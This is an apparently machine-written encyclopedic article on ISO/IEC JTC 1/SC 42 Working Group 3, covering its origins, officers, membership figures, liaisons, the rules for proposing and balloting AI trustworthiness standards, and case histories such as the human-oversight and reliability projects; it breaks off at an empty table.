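# ISO/IEC SC 42 Working Group 3 on AI trustworthiness: history, membership and working methods

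## How the working group was set up and what it is asked to do

Working Group 3 (WG 3) is a group of experts that drafts international standards documents on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI). Its subjects include bias, robustness, transparency, explainability and human control. The group belongs to SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. SC 42 created WG 3 in October 2018 and gave it three reports to write.

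### The chain of committees

Countries take part in ISO and IEC through national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States or NSAI in Ireland. ISO and IEC each have their own technical committees and work together where their fields overlap. Their joint technical committee, JTC 1, covers information technology. Its numbered subcommittees cover particular branches of the field, and SC 42 covers AI. ISO asks SC 42 to lead JTC 1's standardization programme on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

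SC 42 divides the drafting among working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists five within the committee: foundational standards (WG 1), data (WG 2), trustworthiness (WG 3), use cases and applications (WG 4) and computational approaches (WG 5). SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees on subjects such as software testing and health informatics. The trustworthiness group's full name, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3, lists its parent bodies from the top down, followed by the group itself.

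WG 3 writes drafts and works through the comments on them, while SC 42 makes the formal decisions about the group's projects, as the history of the subcommittee by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) shows. At its April 2019 plenary (a meeting of the full subcommittee) in Dublin, SC 42 sent one WG 3 report to ballot, moved the target date of another from August 2019 to the end of May 2020, and confirmed a new editor for a third. It also asked WG 3 to review a study on AI and privacy by SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee, and to send its comments through SC 42's liaison representative. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) from Versailles record similar decisions. The subcommittee appointed convenors, who lead the working groups, and supported a nine-month extension for a project on AI taxonomy over an objection from the United Kingdom.

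A working group can propose new work. In 2021 SC 42 took a WG 3 proposal on testing AI systems to SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering, and the two subcommittees later formed a joint working group on the subject. Experts who join WG 3 can help write its documents, but membership does not give them the power to approve a project or change its deadline.

### Vladivostok, Beijing and the dispute over societal concerns

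JTC 1 voted unanimously to create SC 42 on 6 October 2017, at its plenary in Vladivostok, with 18 national bodies in favour. It had already worked on AI vocabularies, which went back to 1995. In the proposal that IEC (2017) circulated to its management board, JTC 1 argued that more products now used AI effectively and that regulators had begun to take an interest. It wanted standards that would, among other things, "address the interests and concerns of governments and society". It recommended four topics to the new subcommittee: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. The form accompanying the resolution added a fifth, the work of an existing JTC 1 group on big data.

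Under a rule from 2017, the management boards of both ISO and IEC had to ratify the scope of any new JTC 1 subcommittee. IEC's board approved the proposal with societal concerns included. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2017* (2017) records, in the entry for 22 November, that ISO's board ratified SC 42 on the condition that its initial programme leave out both societal concerns and the big data work. The board noted that some of its members had raised concerns but did not record their names or reasons.

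SC 42 took up both exclusions at its first plenary, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. It endorsed JTC 1's plan to transfer the big data work, and the transfer went through on 7 May. It accepted that "societal concerns" was a very broad term that could cover matters both inside and outside JTC 1's field, but asked ISO to lift that exclusion in line with a paper explaining what it had in mind.

On 28 May 2018, ISO's board agreed to admit "certain aspects" of societal concerns to the programme, but its resolution does not specify which ones (ISO, 2018). Later accounts tend to omit this qualifier. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) describes the decision simply as an approval. IEC took no second decision because its first had never excluded the topic. SC 42 got most of what it wanted, but anyone proposing a project on the social effects of AI should not assume that the 2018 decision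 covers it.

The two-step approval also explains why sources disagree about when SC 42 was created. ISO gives the date as 2017, which fits both JTC 1's resolution and the conditional ratification in November. ISO/IEC JTC 1 treats SC 42 as fully established only from May 2018, after the subcommittee had met and the boards had settled the condition. Both dates are defensible, since the decision to create SC 42 came in 2017 and it began work with an agreed programme in 2018.

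### From study group to working group

At its Beijing plenary, SC 42 set up one working group, for foundational standards, and three study groups to look into other subjects. Study Group 2 (SG 2) studied trustworthiness. Its convenor was David Filip, a research fellow at the ADAPT Centre in Trinity College Dublin, and its secretary was Barry Smith. Both came from NSAI.

SG 2 lasted about six months. At the second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, on 8–12 October 2018, it submitted a report on robustness, which SC 42 accepted. SC 42 then set up WG 3, with Filip as convenor, and handed it the studies that SG 2 had not finished. It also approved the new group's first three projects, all of them technical reports, which inform and set no requirements:

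- TR 24027, on bias in AI systems and in decisions that people make with their help, under Jutta Williams of the United States;
- TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, under Orit Levin, also of the United States;
- TR 24029-1, an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, under Arnault Ioualalen of France.

Germany had already proposed a fourth project, on risk assessment, which SG 2 and the plenary discussed in Sunnyvale. SC 42 put it to a ballot, and in February 2019 it became WG 3's project on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894.

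At Sunnyvale, SC 42 also assigned the disputed societal concerns, "for now", to tasks and projects of WG 3 and WG 4. Six months later, in Dublin in April 2019, it approved a project under WG 3 for an overview of ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368, while WG 4 continued to cover the subject through its use cases. ISO's board had struck the topic from the programme in 2017. In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposal for guidance on how to address such concerns.

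### The mandate

In the 2021 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives WG 3's official terms of reference as "Standardization in the area of AI Trustworthiness". The plan adds that WG 3 inherited the remainder of SG 2's terms of reference for study, but does not list them. The quoted phrase is broad, so the projects that SC 42 has assigned to the group, eleven by September 2021, are a better guide to what it does.

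| Project | Subject | Approved for WG 3 |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions | October 2018 |
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | October 2018 |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | October 2018 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | February 2019 |
| TR 24368 | Ethical and societal concerns | April 2019 |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety | April 2020 |
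| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | May 2020 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks: formal methods | June 2020 |
| TS 6254 | Explainability | February 2021 |
| TS 5471 (later TS 25058) | Guidance on evaluating quality | May 2021 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | August 2021 |

The early entries mostly survey problems, while later ones tend to offer guidance on addressing them. This trend continues in a later progress report by WG 3 to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which includes drafts on the treatment of unwanted bias and on a taxonomy of transparency.

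Some of WG 3's work has also moved to joint groups. WG 3 developed the functional safety report in liaison with an IEC subcommittee, SC 65A. In 2023, SC 42 and SC 65A agreed to form a joint working group, JWG 4, which now develops the follow-up documents. Testing has moved to JWG 2, a joint group with SC 7. The management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and the guidance on assessing an AI system's impact, ISO/IEC 42005, belong to WG 1, although both bear on whether people can trust an AI system. Anyone with a proposal in these areas would do well to look at those groups first.

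### What "trustworthiness" covers

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (TR 24028, 2020) contains WG 3's working definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A stakeholder is any person or organisation that a decision or activity can affect, or that believes it is affected. "Verifiable" means that someone can confirm with objective evidence, not just a developer's assurance, that the system meets specified requirements.

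The definition lists reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability as examples of characteristics. Which of them matter depends on the product and the setting. ISO's *It's all about trust*, an article based on an interview with Filip, contrasts a poor music recommender with a poor algorithm for cancer diagnosis, which would clearly do more harm.

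TR 24028 distinguishes trustworthiness from trust, which it defines as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a system will behave as intended. People's trust in a system does not always match its quality. Filip makes the same distinction in the interview and says, "We can never guarantee user trust". Filip thinks standards can analyse the aspects of trustworthiness and recommend practices that make systems behave as intended. Filip also thinks people fear AI for the wrong reasons, and worries less about a malicious machine than about a lack of transparency, which could let a deep-learning system make a decision that a human should have checked but did not.

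Most of TR 24028 surveys what can go wrong with AI systems and possible remedies. The threats include data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns), adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), model stealing, bias, unpredictability, opaqueness and hardware faults. The remedies include explanations of a system's output, points at which a human can step in, and tests of robustness. The report treats trustworthiness both as a property of a system and as a continuing process inside an organisation, which helps explain why WG 3's projects include both a document on risk management and one on mathematical methods for neural networks.

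TR 24028 is also meant to help the standards community find gaps in standards. It identifies one in the existing ISO/IEC data quality model, which was built for conventional software and does not cover bias in an AI system's data. It suggests that the existing quality standards may need to be extended. SC 42 approved WG 3's project on a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, in May 2020, the same month TR 24028 was published.

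The scope of TR 24028 excludes levels of trustworthiness, so the report contains no threshold a company could pass to show that its system is "trustworthy to TR 24028". While the report was still in preparation, ISO misleadingly introduced it as an example of WG 3's "normative documents", a term for documents that set requirements.

### ANSI, NSAI and the other trustworthiness group

ANSI, the American standards body, holds the secretariat of both JTC 1 and SC 42, and so administers the subcommittee. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, and its committee manager, Heather Benko, also come from ANSI. The officers of WG 3 come from Ireland's NSAI. The September 2025 plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists them as Filip, the convenor, and Aditya Mohan, the secretary. JTC 1's table of officers gives Mohan's post as "SC 42/WG 3 Secretariat", which makes it easier to confuse NSAI's role with ANSI's. The foreword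 to TR 24028 directs questions and feedback to the reader's own national body, so neither ANSI nor NSAI is the general contact for readers of the published documents.

JTC 1 also has a working group called "Trustworthiness", WG 13, which reports directly to JTC 1 and is not part of SC 42. JTC 1 created it in November 2019, a year after WG 3, on the advice of an advisory group that had surveyed trustworthiness work across JTC 1's committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), WG 13 develops concepts, vocabulary and frameworks for information technology in general. Its terms of reference exclude domain-specific work that falls within a subcommittee's scope, which leaves AI to SC 42.

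The two groups share a definition. The advisory group proposed the wording about stakeholders' expectations in 2019 and recommended that all JTC 1 subgroups use it as guidance. TR 24028 has the same wording. WG 13 and SC 42 also exchange liaison representatives. WG 13 published a vocabulary, TS 5723, in 2022. By autumn 2026 its main project, an overview of trustworthiness concepts numbered ISO/IEC 31303, had reached the draft international standard ballot. WG 13's convenor, Johann Amsenga of Luxembourg, announced a resignation shortly before the group's September 2026 meeting, and a call for a successor is due in spring 2027. This does not concern Filip's post in WG 3.

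## Who takes part, who votes and how to join

WG 3's experts draft documents, but only national bodies vote on them in SC 42. Most experts join through a national body, and some through an organisation with a formal link to SC 42.

### What each role may do

The convenor leads WG 3's meetings, reports on its projects at each SC 42 plenary and asks for the decisions the group needs. In the *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* for the October 2024 plenary, Filip (2024) asked SC 42 to ballot two new proposals, give two projects more time, set up a liaison and replace an editor. Filip had planned to recommend five proposals at that plenary, but three needed more work. Anyone proposing a project therefore has to persuade WG 3 before SC 42 sees it.

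The secretary handles the group's documents and meeting arrangements. SC 42 has its own committee manager, who launches ballots and issues calls for experts when the subcommittee asks for them.

A project editor turns the group's contributions and comments into a draft. SC 42 appoints the editor, usually the person nominated in the original proposal. Editors can change during a project. Jutta Williams was the first editor of the report on bias, TR 24027, but SC 42 was looking for a replacement in February 2019. By October 2020, Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom had taken over. SC 42's committee manager and experienced editors have designed training modules for new editors.

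Experts propose text, comment on drafts and agree on the wording by consensus in meetings. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rules of procedure, they act in a personal capacity and do not represent the national body that appointed them. Many also sit on the national committee that decides their country's vote, and they can influence the ballot there.

National bodies join SC 42 either as participating members (P-members), which must vote, or as observing members (O-members), which follow the work. National bodies do not always accept WG 3's recommendations. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record objections to both ballots that WG 3 wanted that October. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the ballot on assessing the reliability of AI systems, and Germany and the United Kingdom objected to the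 ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. SC 42 agreed to hold both ballots anyway, which gave the objectors a second chance to vote against the projects.

Liaisons are other committees and outside organisations that may follow the work and contribute to it, but have no vote.

### The officers

David Filip has been WG 3's convenor from the start. SC 42 reconfirmed the appointment in October 2021 and renewed it for 2025–2027 in Resolution 346 of October 2024. WG 3 has had three secretaries, all from NSAI: Barry Smith, then Noleen Campbell and, since October 2024 or earlier, Aditya Mohan. By late 2026 there was no public sign of a change of convenor or secretary. ISO lists Wael Diab as SC 42's chair until the end of 2027, so the subcommittee will have to fill or renew the posts of chair and WG 3 convenor at about the same time.

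Ireland holds a large share of SC 42's posts for its size. Marta Janczarski, also of NSAI, convenes WG 1, and Mohan is one of the two convenors of the joint group on AI in financial systems. Ireland has one vote in SC 42's ballots, like any other P-member.

### Members of SC 42

WG 3 has no public list of members, so the figures here are for SC 42 as a whole. The earliest come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Diab, 2019), a presentation to other standards bodies. The 2020 figures come from ISO's page on the subcommittee, and the 2025 figures come from the business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1.

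| Date | P-members | O-members | Outside organisations in liaison |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 22 | 14 | 2 |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 8 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 26 |

The subcommittee had 75 national bodies in 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier. The plan also reports more than 800 experts across the subcommittee and about 250 people at each plenary, half of them online.

Not all of these members are active. In its release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), EnterpriseSG, one of the hosts of the April 2026 plenary, expected "more than 35 national bodies" to attend, or about half the membership. Abstentions are also common. When SC 42 voted on WG 3's specification on treating unwanted bias, 28 national bodies were in favour, one was against and 11 abstained. A national body may abstain because it has no expert on the subject, so the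 number of members overstates how many countries examine a given draft.

### Who edits the documents

The nationalities of project editors partly show who does the work. Resolution 377 of October 2024 reappointed editors across SC 42, and ten of those appointments were for documents or studies on WG 3's list.

| Country | Editor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Rania Wazir | Transparency |
| Canada | Olivier Blais | Quality model |
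| Canada | Nicholas Poirier | Study on oversight |
| China | Xiaoqi Cao | Controllability |
| France | Arnault Ioualalen | Robustness of neural networks |
| India | Nisheeth Srivastava | Benchmarking of quality |
| Japan | Takashi Egawa | Human oversight |
| Korea | Jaeho Lee | Explainability |
| Sweden | Viveka Bonde | Societal and ethical concerns |
| United Kingdom | Adam Leon Smith | Unwanted bias |

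Europe and Asia have four editors each on this list, Canada has two, and Africa and Latin America have none. The United States also has none, although it supplied the first editors of two of WG 3's first three reports. Some people edit more than one project. Ioualalen has edited all three parts of the robustness series, and Smith edited both the 2021 report on bias and the later specification. The list leaves out experts who contribute text without editing, and it gives each editor's country but not their employer.

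China has one of the ten editors but claims a much larger role in AI standards overall. In November 2026, the country's market regulator said China was leading the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational, in areas that include data governance and "security and trustworthiness", and 49 are for particular industries. The total covers all of China's work on international AI standards, and the regulator did not say how many belong to WG 3. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) says the 29 are ISO and IEC projects. The example it gives, the data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4, comes from WG 2.

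One of the projects the regulator mentioned, a guideline on the risks of generative AI, does seem to involve WG 3. China says it developed the guideline jointly with several other countries. By October 2024, WG 3's roadmapping group, which looks for gaps and prepares proposals, had drafted a proposal on the same subject.

China's participation is also government policy. Official guidelines from 2024 call for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows standardization in China.

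### Liaisons

Outside organisations can have one of three kinds of liaison. Category A organisations contribute to the whole subcommittee's work. They receive documents, attend meetings and may nominate experts to working groups. Category B organisations only receive information, and SC 42 has none. Category C organisations take part in a particular working group.

In June 2026 ISO listed 26 organisations in Category A. Those with an obvious interest in trustworthiness include:

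- the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles on AI;
- Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups;
- the European Trade Union Confederation;
- the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups.

The three in Category C were the European Parliament; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms; and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies. ISO's list does not show which working groups they take part in. Most outside organisations liaise with SC 42 as a whole, and have to nominate experts to WG 3 if they want to help draft its documents.

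A liaison can have real influence without a vote. The OECD proposed a project that SC 42 has since added to its programme.

SC 42 also has liaisons with other committees, which let them read each other's documents. The two most important to WG 3 are with SC 7 and SC 27. SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, is responsible for the quality standards that WG 3 is extending to AI. In the
 report, Filip thanks SC 7's liaison representative, Domenico Natale, for "invaluable input" on two of the projects to extend them. SC 27 handles security and privacy, and Filip points to its projects for both subjects, so an expert who mainly wants to work on AI security may be better off there.

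WG 3 can ask for a new liaison when a project needs one. While preparing a proposal on watermarking in 2024, it asked for a liaison with ISO's committee on graphical symbols and nominated Tom Lebrun of Canada as the representative. SC 42 approved the liaison and the nomination. Access to documents can be one-way. ISO's June 2026 page shows that SC 42 can read the graphical symbols committee's documents, but does not list that committee among those that can read SC 42's.

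### Who is missing

MLex reported that officials at the April 2026 plenary called for wider participation, particularly from emerging economies. SC 42 had already recognised related challenges for 2024, including becoming more diverse and reaching consumers and groups concerned with AI's effects on society.

The subcommittee replies in the September 2025 plan that its outreach is working. It cites the 15% growth in membership, observers that have become P-members, the OECD project and work planned with the World Economic Forum. It also reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations. Outreach continued in Singapore in 2026 with a training workshop with ANSI and an ISO-led policy workshop alongside the plenary (Indiplomacy, 2026).

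Developing-country membership has grown, but these countries may not hold a third of the votes. The one-third figure appears to cover all 75 national bodies, and the plan does not show how many of the developing countries are P-members. In March 2019, all four SC 42 members from Africa and Latin America (Argentina, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa) were non-voting observers.

Leadership posts are also less evenly spread across countries than membership. Of the 15 convenors of working groups and joint working groups in the 2025 plan, 13 came from Europe, the United States, Japan and Australia. The other two came from China and South Africa, and the South African was supplied by ISO's language committee, not SC 42. None of SC 42's first nine plenaries with in-person attendance took place in Africa or Latin America. Online attendance makes distance less of an obstacle, but it does not help with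 time zones.

The published figures cover countries but not employers, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 800 experts work for AI developers, universities, regulators or charities. SC 42's outreach to consumer and civil-society groups may have changed the balance between companies and other participants, but its plan includes no figures that would show this.

### Routes in

An individual who wants to join should start with their country's national body. P-members usually have a national committee that follows SC 42, often called a mirror committee, which prepares the country's comments and votes. China's has the same number, SAC/SC42. A member of a mirror committee can ask the national body to nominate them to WG 3. Each national body sets its own conditions, and some charge a fee. In general, only P-members and liaison organisations can appoint experts to a working group, so it is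 harder to join from a country that is an observer or not a member.

The nomination matters in practice. When SC 42 chose five people to represent it at MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, it added a note to check that they had been nominated to SC 42.

The main demand on most experts is time. WG 3 held 41 online meetings between the plenaries of April and October 2024, and SC 42 lists "call fatigue" among the problems of its growth. But no single project had more than six meetings, so a newcomer can follow one subject without attending the rest. Travel to plenaries is optional.

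WG 3 is likely to welcome new experts who are willing to write. In the same period it cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had sent in enough material, and Filip asked for "more robust expert engagement". The start of a project is a good time to join, since SC 42 may issue a call for experts and the main decisions about content are still open.

A company takes part the same way, through the employees it puts forward. One with offices in several countries may have staff on several national committees, but it has to persuade the other members of each committee and has no vote of its own in SC 42. A company can also work through an industry body with a liaison, such as MedTech Europe or the Cloud Security Alliance. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller European firms, offers a similar route for companies that cannot spare anyone for regular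 meetings. However, the company then depends on the association to take up its concerns.

A civil-society group can join its national committee, work with an organisation that already has a liaison, or apply for its own. SC 42 has to approve a Category A liaison, and the rules favour international or broadly regional organisations, so a purely national charity will usually have to choose one of the first two. A liaison gives a group direct access to drafts and lets it speak for itself, while national committee members have a say in how their country votes. A group that has the resources for only one should choose the national committee if it expects to oppose a document, because SC 42 can overrule a liaison's comments without losing a vote.

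People who are not ready to join can attend the ISO/IEC AI Workshop, a free series that SC 42 has run twice a year. Outsiders can speak there, and several SC 42 projects began with ideas from the workshops. Attendees do not get access to drafts. As of September 2025, it was unclear whether ISO, IEC or both would continue the series, and in what form.

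## How an idea becomes a published document

National bodies approve a WG 3 document at least twice, once to start the project and once to publish the result. The majority needed depends on whether the document is a Technical Report (TR), a Technical Specification (TS) or an International Standard (IS).

JTC 1 used to have its own supplement to the ISO/IEC Directives, but the *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) announced that a single edition would replace it on 5 October 2026. That edition sets the same thresholds and time limits for all ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026). WG 3's current projects began under the older rules, so their histories do not always match the new ones.

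### Choosing a document type

A Technical Report (TR) only gives information, such as a survey of existing methods, and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A Technical Specification (TS) may set requirements, and suits a subject that is still developing. An International Standard (IS) needs the widest agreement. If SC 42 cannot settle the technical issues with a planned IS in time, it can publish the text as a TS instead.

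| | TR | TS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to start | Simple majority of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Committee draft | Optional | Optional | Usual, but the chair can skip it |
| Final ballot | Eight weeks | Eight weeks | 12 weeks, sometimes followed by another of six |
| Approval to publish | Simple majority of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |

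A technical report is the easiest type of document to start, because SC 42 can register one by resolution at a plenary. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record the registration of a technical report on use cases of human-machine teaming, which went to WG 4. Six months later, SC 42 registered another, on data profiles, over an objection from France. At both plenaries, it sent its proposals for new technical specifications and international standards to a separate ballot.

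A Technical Report is a poor way to save time if the proposer wants to tell companies what to do, because any recommendations would need a second project. In 2024, Filip listed the need for verifiable requirements that could support regulation among WG 3's key issues, and a Technical Report cannot contain them. An International Standard can set requirements but does not have to. The planned standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance instead.

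### From a gap to a formal proposal

Many of WG 3's ideas come from its roadmapping group, which David Wotton and Harm Ellens led in 2024. The group keeps a matrix showing which characteristics of trustworthiness WG 3's documents cover. It has also looked for gaps by comparing the documents with outside frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. In October 2024 the gaps included safety in general and the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks.

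If an idea needs more study, SC 42 can register it as a preliminary work item (PWI), either at a plenary or by correspondence. The decision must include a title, a scope, a justification and the group that will do the work. In April 2024 SC 42 registered three PWIs for WG 3: reliability, "fact labels" for trustworthiness, and applying the methods for assessing neural networks to other algorithms. It issued a call for experts for each.

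The PWI stage is optional and does not always lead to a project. Under the new rules, a PWI that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months lapses automatically. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) gives April 2027 as the transition deadline for existing PWIs.

The formal step is a new work item proposal (NP), submitted on ISO's Form 4. The proposer can be a national body, another committee, SC 42's secretariat, a Category A liaison or the senior management of ISO or IEC. Because working groups and individual experts cannot submit an NP themselves, WG 3 asks SC 42 to put its proposals to a ballot.

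The proposer has to justify the project, nominate a project leader and suggest a working group. The proposal should come with a first draft, or at least an outline. Since October 2026 the proposer also has to consider how the subject might affect people differently by gender, and explain how the project fits the committee's strategic business plan. ISO (2026) says that a proposal may depart from the plan if the proposer explains why, and that departures may point to new developments.

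National bodies then vote by correspondence. The NP ballot lasts 12 weeks, or eight if SC 42's chair decides to shorten it after consulting the proposer and others. A proposal has to pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the P-members voting must be in favour. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without a written justification.
- At least five P-members that voted in favour must commit to nominating experts. The minimum is four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members, but SC 42 is well above that size.

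If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find them. Proposers would do well to find five countries willing to supply experts before the ballot opens, since votes in favour will not make up for a shortage of experts.

### Two proposals that went to a ballot

In 2024 SC 42 held an internal ballot on whether to launch the roadmapping group's proposal on the risks of generative AI. There were 23 votes in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions. Filip described this as a 79.3% mandate, a figure that leaves out the abstentions:

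23 ÷ (23 + 6) = 23 ÷ 29 = 79.3%

If abstentions had counted, support would have been 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, less than two-thirds. NP ballots are counted the same way. A country that wants to stop a project therefore has to vote against it and say why, because an abstention makes it no harder to reach two-thirds.

The internal ballot allowed the new work item proposal (NP) ballot to go ahead, and the NP ballot opened on 30 October 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). The proposal was for a technical specification (TS), now numbered 25568. *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a page from the German national body, DIN, shows that the project began in WG 3 on 12 February 2025. The proposal therefore passed, though the page does not give the vote.

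The committee draft went out for comment on 8 May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft covers where the risks of generative AI come from, who faces them, and how to analyse and treat them. By late 2026 there was no public sign that it had moved to the next stage.

The reliability proposal met more open opposition. It began as PWI 42118, and WG 3 held five meetings on it between the April and October 2024 plenaries. WG 3's *Outline for Form 4* (2024) was in its fifth version by late August, when experts had less than two weeks to comment.

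The assessment described in ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* would estimate how well a system can run without failure for a given time in a specific setting, but would not determine whether the system's output is correct, fair or safe.

SC 42 agreed to an NP ballot in Resolution 354 of October 2024, despite objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazil, Germany and Luxembourg abstained. The resolution does not give reasons for the objections or abstentions.

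An objection at a plenary does not count as a vote in the NP ballot. Even if all three objectors had voted against the proposal, six votes in favour would have been enough to approve it (6 ÷ 9 = 66.7%), as long as nobody else opposed it and five of the six offered experts.

The ballot opened on 4 November 2024, according to ISO/IEC (2024), and the proposal passed. DIN's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* lists 12 February 2025 as the project's start date, the same as for the project on generative AI. It does not show the vote count or how the three objectors voted.

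The reliability project, now TS 25570, has moved more slowly. Experts began studying a working draft on 27 May 2026, almost three weeks after the generative-AI project had sent out its committee draft (ISO/IEC, 2026). The earlier opposition could explain the gap, but so could a harder subject or a shortage of contributions.

### Drafts, comments and the final ballot

Once a project is approved, its experts write a working draft. The new rules require a project leader, who manages the work, and allow a separate editor. This stage has no vote and lasts until the experts agree that the draft is ready for wider comment. They cannot widen the project's scope without approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting.

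SC 42 then circulates the text as a committee draft (CD) to its P-members and O-members. These national bodies normally have eight weeks to comment, and can have up to 16, but they do not vote. This is the main opportunity to change the technical content. Experts who want a change do best to get it into their country's comments on the CD, because later changes can mean another ballot.

The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks. Experts then decide what to do with each one at a comment resolution meeting, usually of WG 3. They must respond to every comment but do not have to accept it. In April 2024, SC 42 added a rule that national bodies must have at least four weeks to reply if an issue needs their answer and the meeting has not considered it.

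A planned IS may go through several CDs before SC 42's chair decides that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue, after a process that has tried to take everyone's views into account. It does not require unanimity, so persistent opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough.

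The next draft, the Draft International Standard (DIS), goes to every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that only observe SC 42, for a 12-week vote. National bodies must give technical reasons for voting against it and cannot make a vote in favour conditional on changes.

A DIS is harder to approve than a TS because it must meet two thresholds. At least two-thirds of the P-members voting must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Since abstentions do not count, the second threshold requires at least three-quarters of counted votes to be in favour. With 40 counted votes, all from P-members, 27 in favour and 13 against would be enough to approve a TS, but a DIS would need at least 30 in favour.

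If a DIS passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the revised text usually becomes a Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), which goes to a six-week vote with the same approval thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes to the FDIS, even in response to comments. If a DIS fails, the chair can put a revised version to another vote, return it to the CD stage or turn it into a draft TS. SC 42 can also cancel the project.

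A TS or TR skips the DIS and has one eight-week ballot. Technical changes after that ballot require a second ballot, as happened with the TS on unwanted bias. Once P-members have approved the text, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit it for publication. ISO and IEC are supposed to publish an approved FDIS within six weeks.

With the default periods, the ballots and consultations take 38 weeks for an International Standard that goes through every stage, and 20 weeks for a Technical Specification without a committee draft. The rest of a project's time goes on writing, dealing with comments and administration. Under the new rules, every project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, and only an International Standard can get an extension.

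### Human oversight, from study to draft standard

The project on human oversight began as preliminary work item (PWI) 18966. WG 3 considered both the technical means of controlling an AI system and how an organisation should govern and manage oversight. The technical side became a proposal for an International Standard, ISO/IEC 42105, and the proposal won approval in August 2023. WG 3 kept the PWI open for the governance side, but in October 2024 it decided that a second proposal needed more work.

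In April 2024, SC 42 unanimously clarified the scope of 42105 in Resolution 320. The document now gives guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems" throughout their life cycle, and extends TS 8200, WG 3's specification on controllability. Six months later, Filip still listed the boundary between oversight and WG 4's work on human-machine teaming as a coordination problem.

The project has fallen well behind the dates in Filip's October 2024 report:

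| Step | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 29 September 2024 | Consultation opened on 20 December 2024 |
| DIS | 28 February 2025 | Ballot opened on 24 November 2025 |
| Publication | 31 March 2026 | No public sign of publication by late 2026 |

The plan's date for the CD had already passed when Filip presented it, and WG 3 then hoped to have the CD within a month. Based on the dates in ISO/IEC (2024) and ISO/IEC (2025), the CD consultation opened almost three months late and the DIS ballot was almost nine months late.

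The DIS ballot was due to close on 16 February 2026. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* still lists the document as a DIS, so it has reached the main vote but, as far as the public record shows, has not reached the final text.

The DIS stage can also let people outside the committees comment. DIN offered the draft *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) for sale from €74.40 and ran a public enquiry in Germany until the day the international ballot closed. Readers elsewhere can ask their own national body whether it does the same.

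### Review and follow-up documents

Each published document has a stability date, the year until which SC 42 expects to leave it unchanged. For a first edition, this can be no more than five years away. Before that date, SC 42 has to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. It can confirm a document any number of times, for up to 12 years each time. Rossi says these rules will apply from May 2027, when they replace ISO's existing system of periodic reviews.

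SC 42 can also revise a document early. WG 3's guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, TS 25058, came out in January 2024. ISO/IEC (2024) list it as due for revision from July 2025, 18 months later.

A revision produces a new edition of the same document. WG 3 has more often developed a subject by starting another document, which needs its own approval and drafts. The table shows four examples. The scopes of the published documents come from iTeh Standards' catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

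| Subject | Earlier document | Later document |
|---|---|---|
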